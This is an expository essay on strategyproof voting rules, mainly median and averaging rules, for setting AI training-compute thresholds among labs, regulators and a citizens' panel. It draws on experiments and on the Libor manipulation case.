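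The evenly spaced rule, in the last row, places its fixed reports at equal steps across the range. Its outcome of 26 is close to the average of the five peaks, 25.9, and Elkind and colleagues describe the rule as an approximation to the average. Unlike an average, it is strategyproof. When opinion is polarized, it gives the minority more influence than the median rule does. If two participants report 23 and three report 28, the median rule gives 28, the majority's report. The evenly spaced rule gives 26, three-fifths of the way up the range, because three of the five participants reported 28. Jennings and colleagues prove that it is the only strategyproof rule that always splits the range in proportion like this.

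### Small departures

Committees often average the two middle reports when the number of participants is even, which takes the rule outside Moulin's family. If a Lab D joins with a peak of 27, the two middle reports become 26.5 and 27, and their average is 26.75. Lab A, whose peak is 26.5, can then report 26 instead, which makes the middle reports 26 and 27 and brings the average down to its peak. An extra fixed report removes this incentive. Six participants call for five fixed reports, so the designers can put two at each end of the range and the fifth at, for example, 26. The outcome is then 26.5, and Lab A gains nothing by lying.

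The other habit is rounding. A committee that wants a whole power of ten might round a median of 26.5 up to 27. If Lab A would rather have 26 than 27, it can report 26.4, and the committee will round down. The committee can avoid this by accepting only whole powers as reports. Lab A then reports whichever of 26 and 27 it prefers, and gets it. Weymark shows that Moulin's theorem holds for any set of permitted numbers, including a list of whole powers.

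Rounding does no damage if Lab A dislikes 26 and 27 equally, as the example has assumed so far. Massó and Moreno de Barreda (2011), in *On Strategy-proofness and Symmetric Single-peakedness*, found that some rules besides the generalized medians are also strategyproof when every participant dislikes a threshold that is too high as much as one that is too low by the same amount. These additional rules are medians with jumps, which rounding can produce. But a designer who relied on this result would have to assume that regulators and labs all have such symmetric preferences, an assumption that generalized median rules don't need.

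### The same rules as a ladder of votes

Jennings and colleagues also describe Moulin's family by means of what they call a grading curve. For each possible threshold *y*, the designers choose a share of the participants, *g*(*y*), that must support going at least that high. The required share may rise as *y* rises but may never fall. The outcome is the highest *y* at which

(number of participants who report *y* or more) ÷ *n* ≥ *g*(*y*).

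For the median, *g* is 50% everywhere, while for the evenly spaced rule it rises linearly from 0% at 23 to 100% at 28.

| Possible threshold | Share who report at least this | Share needed, median | Share needed, evenly spaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 100% | 50% | 20% |
| 25 | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| 26 | 60% | 50% | 60% |
| 26.5 | 60% | 50% | 70% |
| 27 | 40% | 50% | 80% |

The median rule stops at 26.5, beyond which there is too little support, and the evenly spaced rule stops at 26. Requiring 100% support at every step above 23 would give the lowest report, and requiring 20%, or one participant in five, would give the highest.

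The curve is more practical to write into a law than a list of fixed reports, because it doesn't have to change whenever the number of participants does. With six participants instead of five, for example, the evenly spaced rule needs five fixed reports, all at new positions.

The median also suits a large public consultation. Among thousands of people, no individual can noticeably shift the result, so every anonymous rule is trivially strategyproof and the danger comes from organized groups. *Social choice in large populations with single-peaked preferences* shows that an anonymous rule resists manipulation by groups exactly when it amounts to a series of yes-or-no votes between neighboring outcomes, in which the support needed to move higher never falls. Organizers could ask people whether the threshold should go from 10^24 to 10^25, then from 10^25 to 10^26, and so on, so nobody would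 have to come up with their own number.

### FLOP or powers of ten

A rule that picks a report by its rank picks the same one whether the reports are written as powers of ten, as in the example so far, or in FLOP, as the law might state the threshold. In FLOP, the five reports are 10^24, 10^25, 3.2 × 10^26, 10^27 and 10^27. Their order is unchanged, so the middle one is still Lab A's.

The evenly spaced rule depends on the unit. Equal steps in FLOP between 10^23 and 10^28 put the four fixed reports at about 2, 4, 6 and 8 × 10^27. These are all higher than any participant's report, so the fifth lowest of the nine numbers is the participants' highest report, 10^27. Equal steps in powers of ten gave 10^26, so changing the unit raises the threshold tenfold even though no participant has changed their mind. Averages also depend on the unit.

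Jennings and colleagues prove that, apart from rules that ignore the reports, the rank rules are the only anonymous and strategyproof rules that give the same answer under every order-preserving change of scale. The evenly spaced rule is still usable if a law lists its four fixed reports explicitly, because a fixed report at 10^26 FLOP is the same threshold in any notation. But a law that required only "evenly spaced" fixed reports would leave open the choice of scale, which can change the threshold by a factor of ten.

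Rank rules are also attractive for capability thresholds, whose scales are less settled than FLOP. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after its first stage of training, and perplexity is the exponential of that loss. Some participants might think in terms of loss and others in terms of perplexity. A median rule gives the same threshold either way, so participants can't change the result by arguing over which unit to use.

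### Who sets the fixed reports, and when

Given the same five honest reports, the rules in Moulin's family can produce any threshold from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, and with six fixed reports they can go beyond that range. The choice of fixed reports can therefore matter more than anything a participant does afterwards. Strategyproofness is no help in making that choice, because all these rules are strategyproof.

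Where to place the fixed reports depends on how cautious the legislature wants to be. If it fears missed dangers more than needless tests, it can move them down. It can also make the rule more cautious at some thresholds than at others. For example, fixed reports at 23, 23, 26 and 28 let three of the five participants set any threshold up to 10^26, the figure in the American state laws, but require four to go higher. In the example this rule gives 26, because only three participants want more than that. Fixed reports can also offset a lopsided membership. If a legislature thinks three labs among five participants is too many but can't change who takes part, it can use the second-lowest report instead of the median. In the example, that lowers the result from 26.5 to 25.

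Interested parties will see this too, so Labs B and C would lobby for fixed reports at 28 and the panel for fixed reports at 23. Moulin's theorem doesn't cover that contest. Some of the bargaining over the number would become bargaining over the rule. That argument might be calmer if the rule governed many future thresholds, since a lab that can't tell where its interests will lie in five years has less reason to insist on a particular rank. For a single threshold, with peaks that everyone can guess, bargaining over the rule would differ little from bargaining over the number.

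The legislature has to choose the fixed reports before the other reports come in. An official who has already seen those reports can get almost any outcome by choosing the fixed ones. Even adjusting the fixed reports automatically does harm. Suppose the rule spaces its four fixed reports evenly between the lowest and highest reports received, instead of between 23 and 28. With honest reports, the fixed reports are 24.6, 25.2, 25.8 and 26.4, and the outcome is 25.8. If the panel reports 23 instead of 24, the fixed reports drop to 23.8, 24.6, 25.4 and 26.2, and the outcome drops to 25.4. By exaggerating, the panel has moved the outcome 0.4 in its favor, and the labs now have a reason to exaggerate in the other direction.

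## What happens to averages when people exaggerate

Averaging lets nearly every participant pull the result toward its own peak by exaggerating, which no participant can do under the median rule. The five peaks in the example, as powers of ten, are 24, 25, 26.5, 27 and 27, and their average is 25.9. If Lab C reports 28 instead of 27, the average rises to 26.1, which Lab C prefers. If the citizens' panel reports 23 instead of 24, the average falls to 25.7, which the panel prefers. Galton complained in 1907 that averaging gives cranks influence in proportion to their crankiness, and it also gives sensible people a reason to exaggerate.

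### Where the exaggeration stops

Once one participant exaggerates, the others have a reason to respond. The table shows one possible sequence, in which participants take turns switching to whatever report suits them best at that moment. Reports must stay between 23 and 28.

| Step | Panel, regulator, Labs A, B and C | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | 24, 25, 26.5, 27, 27 | 25.9 |
| The three labs go up to 28, one after another | 24, 25, 28, 28, 28 | 26.6 |
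| Lab A, which wants 26.5, comes down a little | 24, 25, 27.5, 28, 28 | 26.5 |
| The panel drops to 23 | 23, 25, 27.5, 28, 28 | 26.3 |
| The regulator drops to 23 | 23, 23, 27.5, 28, 28 | 25.9 |
| Lab A goes back up to 28 | 23, 23, 28, 28, 28 | 26 |

The sequence stops at 26 because no one can exaggerate any further. The panel and the regulator want a lower threshold but are already reporting the bottom of the range, and the labs want a higher one but are already reporting the top. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no participant can do better by changing only its own report.

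Renault and Trannoy (2003), in *Protecting Minorities through the Average Voting Rule*, proved that averaging always has exactly one equilibrium outcome. In equilibrium, everyone whose peak is above the outcome reports the top of the range, here 28, and everyone whose peak is below it reports the bottom, here 23. Suppose there were two equilibrium outcomes, one higher than the other. Everyone whose peak is at or above the higher outcome also has a peak above the lower one, so they would all report 28 at the lower outcome. Everyone else would report 23 at the higher outcome. No one would then report a higher number at the higher outcome than at the lower one, so its average could not be higher, which is a contradiction.

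The same reasoning gives the outcome itself. If *k* of the five participants report 28 and the others report 23, the average is 23 + *k*. Extreme reports can therefore produce only the whole numbers from 23 to 28, and the four between the ends are the fixed reports of the evenly spaced median rule. The equilibrium outcome of averaging is

med(*p*₁, …, *p*₅, 24, 25, 26, 27),

where each *p* is a participant's true peak. This is what the evenly spaced rule would give if everybody were honest. Sometimes the median of these nine numbers is a participant's peak and not one of the fixed reports. That participant then adjusts its own report to hold the average exactly where it wants it.

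In *Generalized average rules as stable Nash mechanisms to implement generalized median rules*, Yamamura and Kawasaki (2013) extended the result from the plain average to a wide class of rules. They also proved that, for generalized averages, sequences like the one in the table end at an equilibrium whatever the starting reports. Participants therefore don't have to work out the equilibrium in advance if they can keep revising their reports.

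### What the exaggeration costs

In the example, the maneuvering moves the threshold only from 25.9 to 26. Other peaks would produce a larger change. If the panel and the regulator wanted 23 and the three labs wanted 26, the honest average would be 24.8. The labs could all report 28 and get exactly 26, which is about sixteen times as high in FLOP as the honest average.

In *Assessing the Extent of Strategic Manipulation*, Renault and Trannoy (2011) calculated how far the strategic outcome can be from the honest average in large groups. If the honest average is in the middle of the range, the strategic outcome is within about a fifth of the range on either side. On a scale from 10^23 to 10^28 FLOP, that is roughly a factor of ten each way. They consider this a point in favor of averaging, because a median can be anywhere in the range under the same conditions, even at one end when opinion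 is polarized.

A legislature that wants a compromise in such cases can get it from the evenly spaced median rule without anyone having to lie. Averaging reaches the same outcome only if all participants are equally ready to exaggerate. If the panel and the regulator report honestly and the labs exaggerate, the threshold is 26.5 instead of 26, as the third row of the table shows. A company's lobbyists may find it easier to exaggerate than a citizens' panel does, because the panel has to explain its number in public.

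Averaging also hides what participants want. The final reports are 23, 23, 28, 28 and 28, and nobody could tell from them that the regulator would be happy with 25 or Lab A with 26.5. An official who wanted to know how close the parties were to agreement would learn only which side each was on.

The permitted range also matters more. If participants could report anything up to 30, the panel and the regulator would still report 23, Labs B and C would report 30, and Lab A could get its own peak of 26.5. Raising the limit on reports would raise the threshold, even though nobody wants a threshold near the new limit. With no limits, there would be no equilibrium, because the panel and Lab B could each keep canceling out the other's last report. Widening the range changes nothing under the median rule.

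Renault and Trannoy give examples of tax systems that work like averages. French firms had to pay a training tax but could choose which schools and colleges received it, so the division of the money was an average of the firms' choices, weighted by what each paid. Firms could split their payment among any number of institutions, but they typically gave it all to one, especially if they were small. The theory predicts this extreme behavior, although small firms may also have wanted to reduce their paperwork.

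### Averaging FLOP instead of exponents

The average of the five exponents, 25.9, corresponds to about 7.9 × 10^25 FLOP. The average of the same five peaks in raw FLOP is about 4.7 × 10^26, almost six times as high, because the two peaks of 10^27 make up most of the total and the panel's 10^24 adds almost nothing.

The unit also determines who can manipulate the result. In raw FLOP, the panel lowers the average by less than a tenth of a percent if it reports 10^23 instead of 10^24. Lab C can raise the average to its own peak of 10^27 by reporting about 3.7 × 10^27, which is well inside the permitted range. If the other participants respond by reporting 10^23, Labs B and C can still get 10^27 by each reporting about 2.5 × 10^27. A committee that averaged FLOP because the law states its threshold in FLOP would give the two labs their preferred threshold.

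### Dropping the highest and lowest reports

A common remedy is the trimmed mean, which drops the most extreme reports and averages the rest. Figure skating has used it to limit the influence of a biased judge. Dropping the highest and lowest of the five honest reports leaves 25, 26.5 and 27, which average 26.17. The panel can no longer lower the result by reporting 23, because its report drops out either way. Lab C, acting alone, can't raise the result by reporting 28 either.

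The regulator can still manipulate the average, because even a report that drops out affects which reports remain. If the regulator reports 23, its report becomes the lowest and drops out, and the panel's 24 joins the middle three. The average falls to 25.83, closer to the regulator's peak of 25. If Lab A instead reports 28 while the others are honest, the middle three are 25, 27 and 27, and the average rises to 26.33.

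In *Trimming Extreme Opinions in Preference Aggregation*, Louis, Núñez and Xefteris (2019) worked out what happens when everybody acts this way. They looked for equilibria in which no group of participants could do better by changing their reports together. Looking for ordinary Nash equilibria would have been little help, because under trimming five identical reports of any number form one. If a single participant reported something else, that report would be dropped. In the equilibria that survive joint changes, participants go to the ends of the range, as they do under a plain average. In the example the reports are again 23, 23, 28, 28 and 28, and trimming leaves 23, 28 and 28.

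| Choice rule | Result if all are honest | Result if all are strategic |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all five | 25.9 | 26 |
| Average of the middle three | 26.17 | 26.33 |
| Median | 26.5 | 26.5 |

Louis and colleagues proved that trimming more reports either moves the strategic outcome toward the median peak and away from the middle of the range, or leaves it unchanged. Someone who trims to get a more moderate result may therefore get a more extreme one. In the example, the middle of the range is 25.5, and dropping each additional pair of reports moves the strategic outcome further above it. The reason to exaggerate disappears only when a single report remains.

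### What people do in the laboratory

These predictions assume that participants see how to manipulate an average and notice that they can't manipulate a median. Louis and colleagues tested both assumptions with 135 students at the University of Cyprus. In each round, groups of five chose a whole number from 1 to 100. Every student had an assigned ideal number, which the others could see, and earned 100 points minus the distance between that number and the group's result. Students could change their reports for at least 20 seconds while watching everyone else's. Almost all the groups played 80 rounds. A third of the students used the plain average, a third the average of the middle three reports and a third the median.

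| Average distance, in points | Plain average | Middle three | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result to the middle student's ideal | 16.95 | 13.26 | 2.30 |
| Report to own ideal, all students | 20.28 | 19.53 | 12.54 |
| Report to own ideal, middle student | 16.98 | 14.27 | 2.78 |
| Report to own ideal, second and fourth students | 22.49 | 23.57 | 10.40 |
| Report to own ideal, students at the two ends | 18.68 | 16.79 | 18.60 |

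Trimming did little to make reports more honest overall, and the difference between the first two columns in the second row is not statistically significant. Under both kinds of average, most reports were at 1 or 100. The results were closer to the strategic prediction than to the honest one, and the strategic prediction received 77% of the weight in an estimate that combined the two.

The median group produced nearly the result that theory predicts because the middle student, whose report decides the outcome, was almost honest. The students at the two ends misreported about as much as they did under a plain average, but their exaggerations rarely affected the result.

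In *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems*, Puppe and Rollmann (2021) found even less honesty in a harder task. In groups of five, 120 participants divided 100 units of money among three projects. Half the groups used the average. The others used the median for each project, scaled up or down so that the three amounts added to 100. Because of the scaling, this rule isn't fully strategyproof. In two of the four sets of preferences tested, one participant could gain by misreporting if the rest were honest, but no participant in that position found the right misreport.

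Under the average, 6.2% of reports matched the participant's true preference exactly, compared with 19% under the scaled median. People quickly learned to exaggerate under the average. When they didn't know each other's preferences, honest reports fell from 21% in the first round to 2% in the fifth, excluding the one role in which honesty was the strategic choice. Under the median, about 60% of reports were the best available response to honest reports from the others, but most of these were not honest. Some participants said afterwards that they had tried to irritate the rest of the group.

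The median still did better for the group. Participants earned about 18% more per round than under the average, even though Puppe and Rollmann had chosen preferences for which both rules should lead to the same outcome in the most natural equilibrium. When everyone knew the others' preferences, 89% of results under the median were Pareto efficient, against 65% under the average. Nunez and Xefteris point out in *Implementation via approval mechanisms* that if all participants report the same number, however bad, no single participant can change the median. Five participants could in principle get stuck at a threshold that none of them wants, but Puppe and Rollmann saw no sign of this.

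The evidence on averages is more mixed than these two experiments suggest. *Strategy versus sincerity in mean voting* (Marchese and Montefiori, 2011) reports an earlier experiment in which groups chose the quantity of a public good by averaging their members' votes. According to Renault and Trannoy, it showed no strong misrepresentation, and the results fell between the honest and strategic predictions. But Puppe and Rollmann cite the same experiment as consistent with their own finding that people vote for extreme values when the best strategy is easy to see.

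People may be even more honest outside the laboratory. In *Participation in Voting over Budget Allocations* (2022), Puppe and Rollmann invited 510 students, in groups of 17, to divide real donations between a campus bicycle workshop and a garden. Half of them used an average and half used a median. Strategic behavior was much rarer than in laboratory experiments. But these students earned nothing from the result and didn't know what the others wanted. An AI lab that faces years of testing costs and knows its rivals' positions from the newspapers is more like the paid participants in Cyprus.

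### Seeing that honesty is safe

People gain nothing by misreporting under a median, so some who do it may not understand that honesty is safe. The economist Shengwu Li proposed a stricter standard in *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (2017). Honesty is obviously safe if, whenever a participant could depart from it, the worst possible result of honesty is at least as good as the best possible result of departing. A participant can check this without working through what others might do. In Li's experiments, people chose the best strategy more often under procedures that met this standard than under equivalent ones that were only strategyproof.

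The median rule doesn't meet this condition. If Lab A honestly reports 26.5, the others might all report 23, and the threshold would be 23. If Lab A reports 27 instead, the others' reports might put the threshold at exactly 26.5. Comparing these two outcomes makes lying look better. To see that lying isn't better, Lab A has to hold the others' reports fixed and compare its own options case by case, as in the previous section's proof.

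Choosing the lowest report can meet the standard if the procedure is right. An official starts at 23 and raises the number in small steps, asking each participant at every step whether to stop. The first to say "stop" fixes the threshold. Lab B, which wants 27, loses nothing by staying silent at 25. If another participant says "stop" there, the threshold is 25, the same as if Lab B had said it. If the number reaches 27, Lab B says "stop" and gets the threshold it wants.

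The same procedure does not work for the median, because the number would stop rising only when a third participant said "stop". The panel might say it at 24 and then see the number rise to 28. Bade and Gonczarowski, in *Gibbard-Satterthwaite Success Stories and Obvious Strategyproofness* (2017), proved that no procedure can make honesty obviously safe under the median. Among rules that adopt any number everyone agrees on, honesty can be made obviously safe only under those that let one participant choose and let the others block choices that are too extreme. The lowest-report rule is a limiting case, in which the others can block any choice above the bottom of the range.

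A body setting AI thresholds probably shouldn't give up the median for this reason. Labs and regulators can hire people who can follow a three-step proof. The citizens' panel is more likely to be persuaded to exaggerate pointlessly, but the organizers could let its members try different reports and see how the median changes.

### Libor

For decades, banks used a trimmed mean to set Libor, the London Interbank Offered Rate, which estimated the interest rate at which large banks could borrow from one another. Loans, mortgages and derivatives worth at least $300 trillion referred to it, according to the Wheatley Review, a 2012 report for the British government. Every working day, a panel of banks for each currency estimated the rates at which they could borrow just before 11 a.m. For most of the 2000s, the dollar panel had sixteen banks. The calculation dropped the four highest and four lowest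 submissions and averaged the remaining eight.

The same banks employed traders whose profits depended on the result. A rise of one basis point (a hundredth of a percentage point) in the three-month rate was worth $250,000 on $10 billion of contracts tied to it.

A hypothetical example shows how little trimming did to stop banks from moving Libor. Suppose the sixteen honest submissions run from 5.01% to 5.16% in steps of one basis point, so that Libor, the average of the middle eight, is 5.085%. If a bank that should submit 5.05% submits 5.07% instead, Libor rises by a quarter of a basis point, which is worth $62,500 to a trader whose contracts gain $250,000 per basis point. If the bank submits 5.20%, its figure is trimmed, but 5.13% replaces 5.05% in the middle eight and Libor rises by a full basis point. The bank with the lowest honest figure, 5.01%, could have the same effect by submitting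 5.20%.

In June 2012 Barclays agreed to pay about £290 million to British and American authorities. The Financial Services Authority found that between 2005 and 2009 its traders had made at least 257 requests for favorable submissions to Libor and to Euribor, the equivalent rate for the euro. Some passed on requests from traders at other banks. During the financial crisis Barclays also submitted rates that were too low, because each bank's submission was public and a high one suggested that other banks were afraid to lend to it. Trimming does little against this motive, because many banks share it and their submissions all move in the same direction.

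UBS settled for about $1.5 billion that December. One of its traders had rewarded brokers for influencing other banks' submissions, partly by placing needless trades that earned the brokers commission. Side payments like these can also distort a median.

The Wheatley Review recommended keeping Libor but changing how banks produced it. It proposed a new administrator, legal regulation of submissions, criminal penalties for manipulation and a requirement that banks support their figures with actual transactions. It also proposed abolishing many of the 150 daily rates, because there was too little trading to check those submissions against, and delaying publication of each bank's figures by three months.

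Another option was to change the formula. In *The Manipulation Potential of Libor and Euribor* (2017), Eisl, Jankowitsch and Subrahmanyam used banks' actual submissions to estimate how far one or several banks could have moved the rates under different formulas, and found that alternative formulas could have reduced the effect of manipulation significantly. On the invented day, the small lie would have had no effect on a median, since a bank that moves from 5.05% to 5.07% stays below the middle. But the large lie, a jump from 5.05% to 5.20%, would have raised the median by one basis point, as much as it raises the trimmed mean. The median works better when submissions cluster tightly around the middle, because a bank that jumps across the middle then moves the result only to a nearby value.

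Regulators eventually replaced the submissions with rates based on actual transactions. In 2017 Andrew Bailey, then head of Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, said that for one of the daily rates the panel banks had made only fifteen relevant transactions in all of 2016, so they were estimating prices in a market with very little trading. Most Libor rates ended after 2021, and the dollar panel stopped in June 2023. The main American replacement, SOFR, is the median rate on actual overnight loans, weighted by loan size. The British replacement, SONIA, is a trimmed mean of the rates on actual overnight transactions. A trimmed mean is much safer for SONIA than it was for Libor, because a bank that wants to move the rate has to lend or borrow real money at a bad price.

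### Wishes and borrowing costs

Libor shows the danger of trimmed means, but it is a poor guide to how a median would work for AI thresholds. Panel banks were supposed to report a fact, the rate at which they could borrow, without regard to what they wanted Libor to be. Under the choice rule, by contrast, Lab B is supposed to report the threshold it wants, which is 10^27.

A bank whose traders gain from every rise in Libor prefers the highest rate allowed. The median rule would give it no reason to hide that preference, but reporting the preference honestly would mean submitting the highest rate whatever its borrowing costs. If the bank's true cost is below the median, it gains by submitting a higher figure.

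Even the fact was partly a judgment, since on many days a bank hadn't borrowed at the rate in question. In July 2025 the UK Supreme Court overturned the convictions of two former traders, Tom Hayes and Carlo Palombo, because the trial judges had told the juries that a submission influenced by trading interests could not be a genuine estimate. The juries should have decided that for themselves.

A lab's estimate of the probability that its model causes a disaster would be a closer AI counterpart to a Libor submission, since the lab has a motive to understate it. Taking the median of several labs' estimates would give a regulator little protection, because most of the estimates could be wrong in the same direction, like the low submissions during the financial crisis. The regulator would need some way to check the estimates against evidence.

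## What median rules cost

A rule that gives nobody a reason to lie can still produce a poor number. By Moulin's theorem, a generalized median with one fewer fixed report than there are participants always picks a Pareto efficient number, but this is a weak guarantee for a single threshold. In the running example, the peaks, as powers of ten, are 24, 25, 26.5, 27 and 27. Every number from 24 to 27 is efficient, so efficiency gives no basis for choosing between 10^24 and 10^27 FLOP.

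Gershkov, Moldovanu and Shi (2013), in *Optimal Mechanism Design without Money*, connect this weakness with the absence of payments. If the threshold were 24 and the participants could pay one another, the three labs would pay for a higher one. Moving to 26.5 would reduce the labs' total loss by 7.5 and increase the total loss of the panel and the regulator by 3, so the labs could compensate both and still come out ahead. When payments are possible, only the numbers with the smallest total loss are efficient. Without payments, many more numbers are efficient, and a legislature needs some other standard for choosing among them.

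### Three measures of loss

The welfare loss of a threshold is how much worse off the participants are under it than under the best possible one. Which threshold is best depends on how one combines their individual losses.

Total distance, Σ|*x* − *pᵢ*|, adds up the distances from the threshold *x* to each participant's peak *pᵢ*. Total squared distance, Σ(*x* − *pᵢ*)², squares each distance before adding, so one peak three steps from the threshold counts as much as nine peaks one step away. The largest distance, max|*x* − *pᵢ*|, depends only on the peak furthest from the threshold.

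| Threshold | How chosen | Total distance | Total squared distance | Largest distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26.5 | Median | 5.0 | 9.0 | 2.5 |
| 26 | Evenly spaced rule | 5.5 | 7.25 | 2.0 |
| 25.9 | Average of honest reports | 5.6 | 7.2 | 1.9 |
| 25.5 | Midpoint of the lowest and highest peaks | 6.0 | 8.0 | 1.5 |

The median minimizes the total distance, the average minimizes the total squared distance, and the midpoint minimizes the largest distance. Of these three, only the median is strategyproof. For example, the panel could lower the midpoint from 25.5 to 25 by reporting 23. The evenly spaced rule is also strategyproof, and its total squared distance here is within 1% of the minimum.

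Nobody can pick a measure on technical grounds alone. Labs B and C would argue for minimizing total distance, which gives 26.5, and the panel for minimizing the largest distance, which gives 25.5. The unit also matters. In raw FLOP, the midpoint between 10^24 and 10^27 is about 5 × 10^26, which is higher than the median. An official who tried to protect whoever was worst off but measured distance in raw FLOP would therefore raise the threshold above the median and leave the panel further from its peak in powers of ten. Total distance avoids this problem because the median minimizes it in either unit.

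### How large the loss can be

Procaccia and Tennenholtz (2013), in *Approximate Mechanism Design without Money*, proposed a test that covers every possible set of peaks, not just the five invented here. For each set, the test divides the loss under the rule by the smallest loss that any number could achieve. The rule's worst-case ratio is the highest value of this fraction. A ratio of 1 means that the rule always finds the best number, and a ratio of 2 means that the loss can be up to twice the minimum. *Anchoring for Truthfulness* (2026) interprets the ratio as a measure of how much requiring strategyproofness increases the loss when there are no payments.

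The median minimizes the total distance between the threshold and the parties' preferred values. If the threshold moves down from the median of five reports, it gets further from at least three of those values and closer to at most two, so the total can't fall. The same is true if it moves up.

For the largest distance, a ratio of 2 is easy to achieve. The smallest possible value is half the gap between the lowest and highest peaks, and an efficient threshold is never further from anyone than the whole gap. Even the rule that picks the lowest report therefore has a ratio of 2. Procaccia and Tennenholtz proved that no strategyproof rule does better if it is deterministic, meaning that it leaves nothing to chance.

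To see why, suppose a strategyproof rule had a ratio below 2, and apply it to two participants with peaks at 24 and 26. Suppose it picks 25.4. Now change the higher peak from 26 to 25.4. The best number is 24.7, which is 0.7 from both peaks, so the rule must pick a number less than 1.4 from each, which means strictly between 24 and 25.4. But if the participant whose peak is 25.4 reports 26 instead, the reports are the same as in the first case and the rule picks 25.4. That participant gains by misreporting, so the rule isn't strategyproof. The same argument works for any other first pick, and it still holds if we add participants with peaks at 25.

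For squared distance, Feldman and Wilf proved in *Strategyproof Facility Location and the Least Squares Objective* that the median has a ratio of 2 and that no deterministic strategyproof rule has a lower one. The total squared distance at any number is the minimum plus *n* times the squared gap between that number and the average. At the median in the example, this is 7.2 + 5 × 0.6² = 9.0. The median is never more than one standard deviation from the average, so the added term can't exceed the minimum, and the total is at most twice the minimum.

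The proof that 2 is also the best possible ratio resembles the one above. If half the participants have peaks at 24 and half at 26, a threshold of 25 gives everyone a squared loss of 1. A threshold of 24 or 26 gives half of them a squared loss of 4 and the rest none, which doubles the total, so a rule with a ratio below 2 must pick a number between 24 and 26. If the upper group's peaks were at that number instead of 26, the rule would have to pick a lower one, but the group could get the number it wants by reporting 26. That takes a joint lie, but if the members switch their reports one at a time, at least one switch must bring the outcome closer to their shared peak, and the member who makes it gains by lying alone.

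The loss is therefore worst when opinion splits into two camps of similar size. If two participants want 23 and three want 28, the median is 28 and the total squared distance is 50. The total falls to 30 at the average of 26, which the evenly spaced rule would also choose.

*Approximately Optimal Mechanisms for Strategyproof Facility Location* (2013) covers all three measures with one formula, the *p*-th root of the sum of the distances each raised to the power *p*. The median's ratio for this measure is 2^(1−1/*p*), and no deterministic strategyproof rule has a lower one. With *p* = 1, the measure is total distance and the ratio is 1. With *p* = 2, the ratio is √2, or 2 for the sum of squared distances. As *p* grows, the measure approaches the largest distance and the ratio approaches 2. *Strategyproof Mechanisms for Euclidean Facility Location Problems under $L_p$-norm Social Cost* (2026)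 studies the same question for choices with two dimensions, where earlier work had settled much less.

These low ratios depend on having a single threshold for everybody. Suppose there were two official thresholds and each participant could follow whichever it preferred. According to *Anchoring for Truthfulness*, the worst-case ratio for total distance then grows in proportion to the number of participants under every deterministic strategyproof rule. One such rule sets the thresholds at the lowest and highest reports. If one of 100 participants wants 23, one wants 28 and the other 98 want 25, this rule gives a total distance of 196, whereas thresholds of 25 and 28 would give a total of 2.

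### Lotteries

A lottery can lower the guaranteed ratio. Procaccia and Tennenholtz describe one that picks the lowest and highest reports with probability 1/4 each and the midpoint between them with probability 1/2. Its ratio for the largest distance is 1.5, which they proved is the lowest any strategyproof lottery can guarantee. If the panel reports 23 instead of 24, the midpoint moves half a step closer to its peak, but the lowest report moves a whole step away. The two effects cancel because the midpoint is twice as likely to be picked.

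| Measure | Best number if all are honest | Lowest ratio without chance | Lowest ratio with a lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total distance | Median | 1 | 1 |
| Total squared distance | Average | 2 | 1.5 |
| Largest distance | Midpoint | 2 | 1.5 |

A lottery protects against the worst case but often does worse in ordinary cases. Feldman and Wilf's lottery for squared distance picks the average of the reports with probability 1/2 and otherwise adopts the report of a participant drawn at random. Its expected loss is exactly 1.5 times the minimum for every set of peaks, which gives 10.8 in the example, compared with 9.0 for the median. The lottery for the largest distance has an expected value of 2.25, compared with 2.0 under the evenly spaced rule.

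The randomized rule also needs stronger assumptions about what participants want. The effects of misreporting cancel for the panel only if it cares about the expected distance from its preferred threshold. If its dislike grows with the square of that distance, its expected loss is 3.375 when it reports honestly and 3.0 when it reports 23, so it gains by lying. The median doesn't have this weakness. A legislature would also struggle to defend a procedure with a 1 in 4 chance of adopting whatever threshold the most permissive lab had asked for.

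### When one party has more at stake

All three measures count a step away from the panel's peak the same as a step away from Lab C's. If each step is ten times as bad for the panel as for anyone else, the weighted total distance is 27.5 at the median, 25 of which comes from the panel's distance. At the panel's own number, 24, the total is 9.5.

With a weight of 100 instead of 10, the total at the median would be 252.5, while the total at 24 would still be 9.5. The worst-case ratio for total distance was 1 when everybody's steps counted equally, but it has no upper limit with unequal weights.

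No other strategyproof rule avoids this. If a rule picked 24 whenever the panel said it cared ten times as much, a panel that cared no more than anyone else would say the same thing, because it would also prefer 24 to 26.5. Gershkov, Moldovanu and Shi (2016), in *Optimal Voting Rules*, state the general principle that, without payments, a deterministic strategyproof rule must treat two participants alike if they rank the outcomes in the same order, even if one feels much more strongly than the other.

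A median ignores how much each party stands to lose, which is a serious objection to using it for catastrophic risks. A lab's loss from a strict threshold is mostly testing costs and delay, which are limited. Someone who might die in an attack with an engineered pathogen could lose far more than ten times as much. Under the median rule, three labs with a mild preference for a high threshold outvote a panel whose members fear for their lives. People with no report are even worse off, because their losses aren't in any of the totals.

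A rule that ignores strength of feeling gives participants no reward for sounding alarmed. Anybody can claim to have a great deal at stake. A lab might argue that strict testing would hand the lead to a careless foreign rival, and that this would be the real catastrophe. Strong feelings can also come from a mistaken estimate of the danger. To weigh them, somebody would have to decide that the panel's steps count for ten and not for two, and no instrument can make that comparison between people. These are reasons not to take participants' word for how much they stand to lose, but they don't show that the losses are equal. A legislature that expects large differences can allow for them in advance.

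### A more cautious rank

The simplest way to do so is to replace the median with a lower rank. The table gives the total distance in the example, first with equal weights and then with the panel's loss counted ten times.

| Rule | Threshold | Equal weights | Panel counts ten times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 26.5 | 5.0 | 27.5 |
| Second-lowest report | 25 | 6.5 | 15.5 |
| Lowest report | 24 | 9.5 | 9.5 |

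Using the second-lowest report instead of the median raises the total by 1.5 if the panel's stake is ordinary and lowers it by 12 if the stake is ten times as large. A legislature that wants the lowest expected total should use the second-lowest report if it thinks the chance of the larger stake is between 1 in 9 and 1 in 3, and the lowest report if it thinks the chance is higher than that.

Gershkov and colleagues also consider a planner who cares only about whoever is worst off. In their 2013 model, this planner picks the lowest report, which is a strategyproof rule. Minimizing the largest distance to any report instead leads to the midpoint, which isn't strategyproof. The rules differ because the worst-off participant in their model is always the one at the low end of the scale, whatever the outcome. That fits a threshold for pathogen risks if the people who want the strictest limits are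 also in the most danger.

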